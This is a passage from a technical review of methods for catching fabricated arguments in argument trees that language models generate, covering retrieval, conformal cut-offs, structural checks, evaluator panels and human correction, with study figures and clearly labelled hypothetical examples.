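3. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared, finds the five abstracts closest in meaning to the claim. The system uses only abstracts dated before the forecasting question closed.
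4. Mixtral classifies each abstract as supporting the claim, attacking it or doing neither.
5. The supporting and attacking abstracts become the arguments in a tree of depth one. Each one gets a base score, and DF-QuAD computes the verdict.

This design uses news abstracts as its arguments, so a model can't invent them, although Mixtral can still misread them. But news abstracts often make poor arguments. With a neutral prior, the design got 63% to 69% of the Metaculus claims right, but only 43% to 49% of those from Good Judgment Open. Gorur and colleagues think the abstracts got very low base scores on the Good Judgment Open claims because they lacked the structure of an argument.

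The other design keeps the generator but puts the retrieved abstracts in its prompt. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with an ordinary ArgLLM, in percentage points. Each figure averages six models, each run both with a neutral prior and with a rated root claim.

| Test set | Depth | *The New York Times* | *The Guardian* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 1 | +6.3 | +5.3 |
| Metaculus | 2 | +1.2 | +2.2 |
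| Good Judgment Open | 1 | −3.1 | +0.1 |
| Good Judgment Open | 2 | −2.5 | −2.0 |

In the figures Gorur and colleagues published, retrieval raised accuracy on Metaculus in 28 of 48 comparisons and lowered it in 14, though they say it improved accuracy "in nearly all variations". On Good Judgment Open, it raised accuracy in 17 comparisons and lowered it in 29. In individual comparisons, Mistral's accuracy rose from 61% to 79% on Metaculus, while Llama-3's fell from 75% to 44% on Good Judgment Open when it used *The New York Times* and also rated the root claim. Five news abstracts may contain little that is relevant to a given question, and a generator that has to use them may write worse arguments than it would from memory.

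These results also provide little evidence about whether retrieval improves scoring. Gorur and colleagues describe changing only the prompt for generating arguments, so the scoring model apparently still doesn't receive the retrieved text. Retrieval may therefore prevent some fabrications without making the remaining ones easier to recognise.

Dejl and colleagues built a system for recommending brain-tumour treatments in which the model that assigns base scores reads all the guideline passages about the treatment in question. They didn't run the model without those passages, so it is not known how much they help.

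For MArgE, the main decision would be what to search for. A search on whether bats are blind should return passages about bat eyesight, which would contradict the invented survey's finding. It would be less likely to show whether anyone conducted such a survey in 1974. Searching separately for each argument would be more thorough, but with nine arguments and five passages for each, the evaluator would have to read 45 passages per claim. If the search for the survey found nothing, the evaluator would still have to decide whether the survey was invented or just missing from the collection.

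### Setting a cut-off from labelled examples

Even when an evaluator has good sources, it is unclear what its scores mean. For instance, nobody knows what share of the arguments that GPT-4o-mini labels "quite certain" are sound. To find out, people could judge a sample of arguments, and the system could then use those judgments to choose a cut-off score and delete every argument below it.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a version of this idea with a statistical guarantee. They based it on conformal prediction, a general technique for attaching a guaranteed error rate to the output of any model, however opaque. They applied it to GPT-4's answers to questions:

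1. A language model splits each answer into *sub-claims*, which are short statements that people can check one at a time.
2. The system gives each sub-claim a confidence score, for example by checking how well it agrees with other answers to the same question.
3. For a set of *n* example answers, people mark which sub-claims are correct. The threshold for an answer is the lowest cut-off that removes all its incorrect sub-claims, which in practice is the highest score that any of them received.
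4. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, *α*. The system sorts the *n* thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one in position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ as the cut-off for new answers. The brackets mean "round up".
5. The system deletes the sub-claims in a new answer that don't clear the cut-off, and combines the rest into a shorter answer.

The method guarantees that the sub-claims left in a new answer will all be correct with a probability of at least 1 − *α*. If no two thresholds are equal, and raising the cut-off can only remove sub-claims, this probability is also at most 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1), so the method doesn't delete far more than it needs to.

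To prove this, suppose the new answer's threshold were also known. If the new answer is no different in kind from the *n* examples, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 positions in the sorted list. So the chance that it is no higher than the *k*-th example's threshold is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − *α* because of how the system chose *k*. When it is no higher, the cut-off removes every incorrect sub-claim.

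### A worked example

The same method could set a cut-off for argument trees. Suppose an evaluator scores arguments as percentages, and people have checked every argument in nine trees. The highest score that a fabricated argument received in each tree, in order, was:

0 (no fabrications), 0.08, 0.12, 0.21, 0.30, 0.38, 0.44, 0.62, 0.91

For an error rate of 20%, *k* is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the cut-off is 0.62. Suppose the evaluator scores a new tree about whether bats are blind. It gives 0.80 to the argument about fruit bats, 0.55 to the invented survey and 0.40 to the recordings from bat retinas. The system keeps only the argument about fruit bats. This removes the invented survey, but also the argument about retinal recordings, which is true but which the evaluator didn't recognise.

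For an error rate of 10%, *k* is 9 and the cut-off rises to 0.91, which deletes all three arguments. A single convincing fabrication in the labelled set caused this. For 5%, *k* would be 10, which is beyond the end of the list, so people would have to label at least 19 trees to achieve that error rate.

The example also shows that the method doesn't make the evaluator any better at recognising fabrications. If the evaluator assigned scores at random, the guarantee would still hold, but the cut-off would usually be so high that few arguments survived. An answer with no arguments left counts as correct because it makes no false statements. The guarantee covers the surviving arguments but not the verdict, which can still be wrong if the system deletes the best argument on one side.

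### What the guarantee assumes and costs

The labelled and new cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them would be equally likely. Drawing both at random from the same collection of claims ensures this. The guarantee would not hold if a cut-off based on common misconceptions were applied to medical claims, or if one based on Llama's arguments were applied to a newer generator whose fabrications are more convincing. Any change to the generator, the evaluator or the subject would therefore require new labels.

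Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee holds only on average across all claims. If 80% of the claims were about misconceptions and 20% about medicine, the system could meet a target of 80% by leaving no fabrications in 90% of the trees on misconceptions but only 40% of those on medicine. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes this limitation and a 2024 method that extends the guarantee to different groups of prompts.

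The guarantee is also an average over the possible sets of labelled examples. With nine labelled trees and a target of 80%, the true success rate of a particular cut-off would typically be about 12 percentage points above or below the target. With 99 trees, the gap would be about 4 points, but people would have to check 891 arguments if each tree had nine.

The other drawback is that answers lose text. Without deletions, every sub-claim was correct in 30% of GPT-4's answers on FActScore, a test that asks for biographies. Mohri and Hashimoto raised this to 80% by deleting sub-claims. They also raised it from 78% to 93% on the question set NaturalQuestions and from 75% to 95% on the mathematics set MATH. They report that the answers kept most of their sub-claims.

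MArgE would probably lose more than this because its evaluator has only seven labels, which allow only seven useful cut-offs. Raising the cut-off past a label deletes every argument with that label, so if GPT-4o-mini labels most arguments "almost certain", one step could remove most of the tree.

### Statements that depend on each other

Deleting sub-claims one at a time can leave the remaining text incoherent. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give an example from a problem about points on a straight line. A model writes two expressions for the slope, then begins a step by setting "these" equal. The original method deletes the second expression but keeps the step that refers to it, so the reasoning can't be followed even though every remaining statement is correct.

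Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, *coherent factuality*, under which each statement must follow from the earlier statements, the question and accepted facts. GPT-4o draws a graph of which statements depend on which. The system can keep a statement only if it also keeps everything that statement depends on, and it chooses among the sets that meet this condition using the same kind of threshold as before. On mathematics problems, they met the stricter standard 90% of the time while keeping at least 80% of the statements. The guarantee no longer held when they ignored the graph in setting the threshold.

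The guarantee now also depends on GPT-4o drawing a suitable graph. Rubin-Toles and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rigorously enforce this, although the graphs met their requirements in practice.

Argument trees have a different type of dependency, because an argument can attack its parent claim instead of following from it. The argument about retinal recordings attacks the invented survey, so if the system deletes the survey, the argument has no parent. The simplest rule keeps an argument only if its parent is kept, which in this case loses a true statement. Since the recordings are also evidence against the root claim, a better system would attach the argument directly to that claim, but a model would have to judge the new relation.

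### Exact checks for structural errors

Some errors in an argument tree are structural rather than factual. A generator might leave out a required part of an argument, attach an argument to a statement that doesn't exist, or produce two arguments that support each other in a circle. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, argue that ordinary software should check for these errors because it can do so perfectly and with very little computation. They mention ArgLLMs as a system that calculates verdicts from scores and relations without checking them.

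One study tested Gemini 3.7 Flash as a reviewer on 112 short texts whose arguments people had mapped by hand as graphs. Each copy of a graph had one defect planted in it, and the model reviewed every copy three times.

| Planted defect | Copies | Found in at least one review | Found in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Duplicate identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| Reference to something that doesn't exist | 112 | 100% | 100% |
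| Circular support | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The model was very good at finding defects, but it also flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%), and its verdict on 6.2% of the correct graphs changed between identical requests. A simple program finds all of these defects, never flags a correct graph, and takes about a millisecond, compared with 2.8 seconds for the model.

Some of the objections matter for any system with supporting and attacking arguments. The model objected to 13.8% of the graphs that contained an exception (a statement that blocks an argument) and to 5.6% of the others. In some cases it had treated the exception as support for the argument it was meant to block. MArgE's evaluator could make a similar mistake, because its prompt doesn't specify whether an argument supports or attacks its parent.

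Another result favours fixed lists of options. When the same model generated graphs itself, it never broke the rules for fields with a fixed list of permitted values. For the field naming the type of reasoning, however, Bąba and Chudziak had only informally told the model to use an established list. The model entered invalid types in 24 of the 112 graphs, and no check could catch them because the permitted values had not been defined. By this standard, MArgE's seven labels are a good choice, since a program can easily reject any other label.

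All of these errors are structural. A program could confirm that every argument in MArgE has one parent, a valid label and fewer than thirty words. It could also check for cycles in the version where Llama adds relations between existing arguments, because the calculation starts at the bottom of the tree and a cycle has no bottom. But the invented survey would pass all these checks. The study doesn't show how well Gemini would recognise a fabricated fact, and its graphs had only three to ten statements.

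Bąba and Chudziak propose running exact checks on every graph, then using logic software to test whether the main claim survives the attacks on it. A language model would handle only the questions that software can't settle. They would add a debate between models only when the system is uncertain, because their earlier work found that debate over confident answers introduced doubt without improving accuracy. People would decide whatever remained. Bąba and Chudziak haven't yet built the whole sequence or measured its effect.

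### A panel of evaluators

Checking facts still takes judgment, and using several evaluators can make that judgment more reliable. If three evaluators each miss 20% of fabrications and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will miss only 10.4%. But models share many of their mistakes, and voting can't correct the ones that all the evaluators make.

The table compares two hypothetical panels in which every evaluator misses 20% of fabrications. In the third column, half of each evaluator's misses are shared by the whole panel, and the other half are independent.

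| Evaluators | Missed by a majority, all misses independent | Missed by a majority, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

When evaluators share mistakes, the panel's miss rate stays at or above 10%, however many evaluators it has. Going from three evaluators to nine triples the cost and lowers the miss rate by 3 percentage points.

Correlated errors also limit the benefit of averaging scores. Under a standard formula, averaging *n* evaluators whose errors have a pairwise correlation of *ρ* reduces random error as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.44, nine evaluators are equivalent to about two independent ones, the figure in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

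A panel made up of one evaluator run several times is the weakest kind. It would help when verdicts change between identical requests, as Gemini's did on 6.2% of correct graphs, but not when the evaluator makes the same mistake every time. Evaluators from different companies should do better, though they aren't guaranteed to be independent.

A panel also needs a rule for combining its scores. Suppose three evaluators give the invented survey 0.05, 0.05 and 0.65, and it is the only argument in the tree. The highest score puts the root claim at 0.825, the average puts it at 0.625, and the median (the middle score) puts it at 0.525. The lowest score gives the same result as the median here, but it would let one ignorant evaluator remove most of a true argument's weight. If the evaluators gave the retinal recordings 0.05, 0.80 and 0.80, the median would keep them at 0.80 and the lowest score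 would reduce them to 0.05.

Gorur and colleagues compared two such rules. When two models in their forecasting system write similar arguments about the same parent claim, the system can merge them and use either the average or the higher of the two scores. They conclude that the average usually works better. However, in all twelve Metaculus results for Llama-3 paired with another model, using trees of depth one and the higher score, the pair's accuracy is identical to the other model's accuracy alone, both with a neutral prior and with a rated claim. That many exact matches would be a remarkable coincidence, so the comparison is weak evidence for either rule.

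### Correcting the tree by hand

People can fix errors that every automatic check has missed. In the example from Freedman and colleagues, lowering one attacking argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 was enough to correct the verdict. That error was easier to catch because the argument contained a fallacy, which a careful reader can spot from the text alone. The invented survey contains no fallacy, since a real survey that found no working retinas would be strong evidence. To catch it, a reader would have to know about bats or look for the survey, and the system doesn't show that this argument needs more checking than any other.

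The correction also applies to just one tree. If the system makes the same mistake about the next claim, someone has to find and fix it again. Dejl and colleagues designed *ArgEval* to avoid this. Instead of generating new arguments for every case, it prepares one general tree for each possible decision and reuses it:

1. A language model reads the relevant guidelines and lists the available options, such as different brain-tumour treatments.
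2. For each option, it writes arguments for and against, gives them base scores, and states the conditions under which each argument applies. One argument against surgery, for instance, applies only to patients aged 65 or over.
3. For a new patient, the model extracts facts such as age and tumour location from the case description.
4. Software removes the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet, along with everything beneath them, and DF-QuAD calculates a score for each treatment.

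Anyone who corrects a general tree therefore changes the recommendation for every later patient to whom the corrected argument applies.

### One correction, many cases

Dejl and colleagues showed this with an invented patient, an 85-year-old man with a tumour in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The system wrongly scored two unsuitable treatments, surgery and high-dose radiotherapy, just above 0.5.

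For radiotherapy, they lowered the scores of the four supporting arguments, which ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, to 0.75. They raised the scores of the two attacking arguments, one from 0.85 to 0.97 and the other from 0.80 to 0.90. For surgery, the arguments were fine, but the system hadn't recognised that surgeons can't safely remove a tumour from the thalamus. They added this to the definitions the model uses to extract facts about a patient, and the score for surgery fell from 0.51 to 0.02.

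All nine recommendations for this patient then matched the labels based on an oncologist's advice. Across the 360 invented patients, the match rate rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, or about 250 more correct recommendations out of 3,240. A third of the patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so the clarified definition alone could have corrected the advice on surgery for up to 120 patients.

Two small corrections produced an impressive improvement, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers made the corrections themselves, knew the right answers, and chose a version of ArgEval because it had room for improvement. The 360 patients included the one they had used to make the corrections. Before the corrections, this version did worse than its underlying model, gpt-oss-20b, which scored 87.8% when asked directly. Afterwards it was ahead by about three recommendations, though it also ranked the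 treatments better and used far less computation. A mistaken correction would affect later patients just as easily as a correct one.

ArgEval suits decisions that come up repeatedly under the same guidelines. MArgE evaluates unrelated claims, so correcting an argument about bats, for example, would improve the scoring of few later claims.

### Can people find the faulty argument?

The radiotherapy correction shows how hard it can be to see which arguments matter. Under DF-QuAD, the treatment came out at 0.515 with the original scores and 0.4995 with the corrected ones. Six changes, most of them fairly large, moved the result by less than 0.02, just enough to cross the threshold.

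If a user had found that one of the four supporting arguments was fabricated and deleted it, the treatment's score would have fallen by less than 0.001, whichever argument it was. Deleting any two would still have left the score above 0.5. Together, however, the four arguments are decisive, since the treatment would score 0.015 without them.

For large trees, Freedman and colleagues suggest using existing methods to estimate how much each argument contributes to the result, so that people need to check only the most important ones. But a method that measured importance by removing one argument at a time would rate all four supporters as unimportant. Users would also need to see the effect of removing groups of arguments.

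It is unknown whether people can find the faulty argument, because Dejl and colleagues left user studies to future work, as did ArgLLMs and MArgE. The published examples show the easier part, which is what happens after someone has found the error.

A useful experiment would give participants trees that each contain one known fabrication, and record how often they find it, how long they take, and how many true arguments they wrongly mark down. Only half of the participants should see the evaluator's scores. The scores might direct people to the fabrication, but people might also not think to check a fabrication that the evaluator had rated "almost certain".
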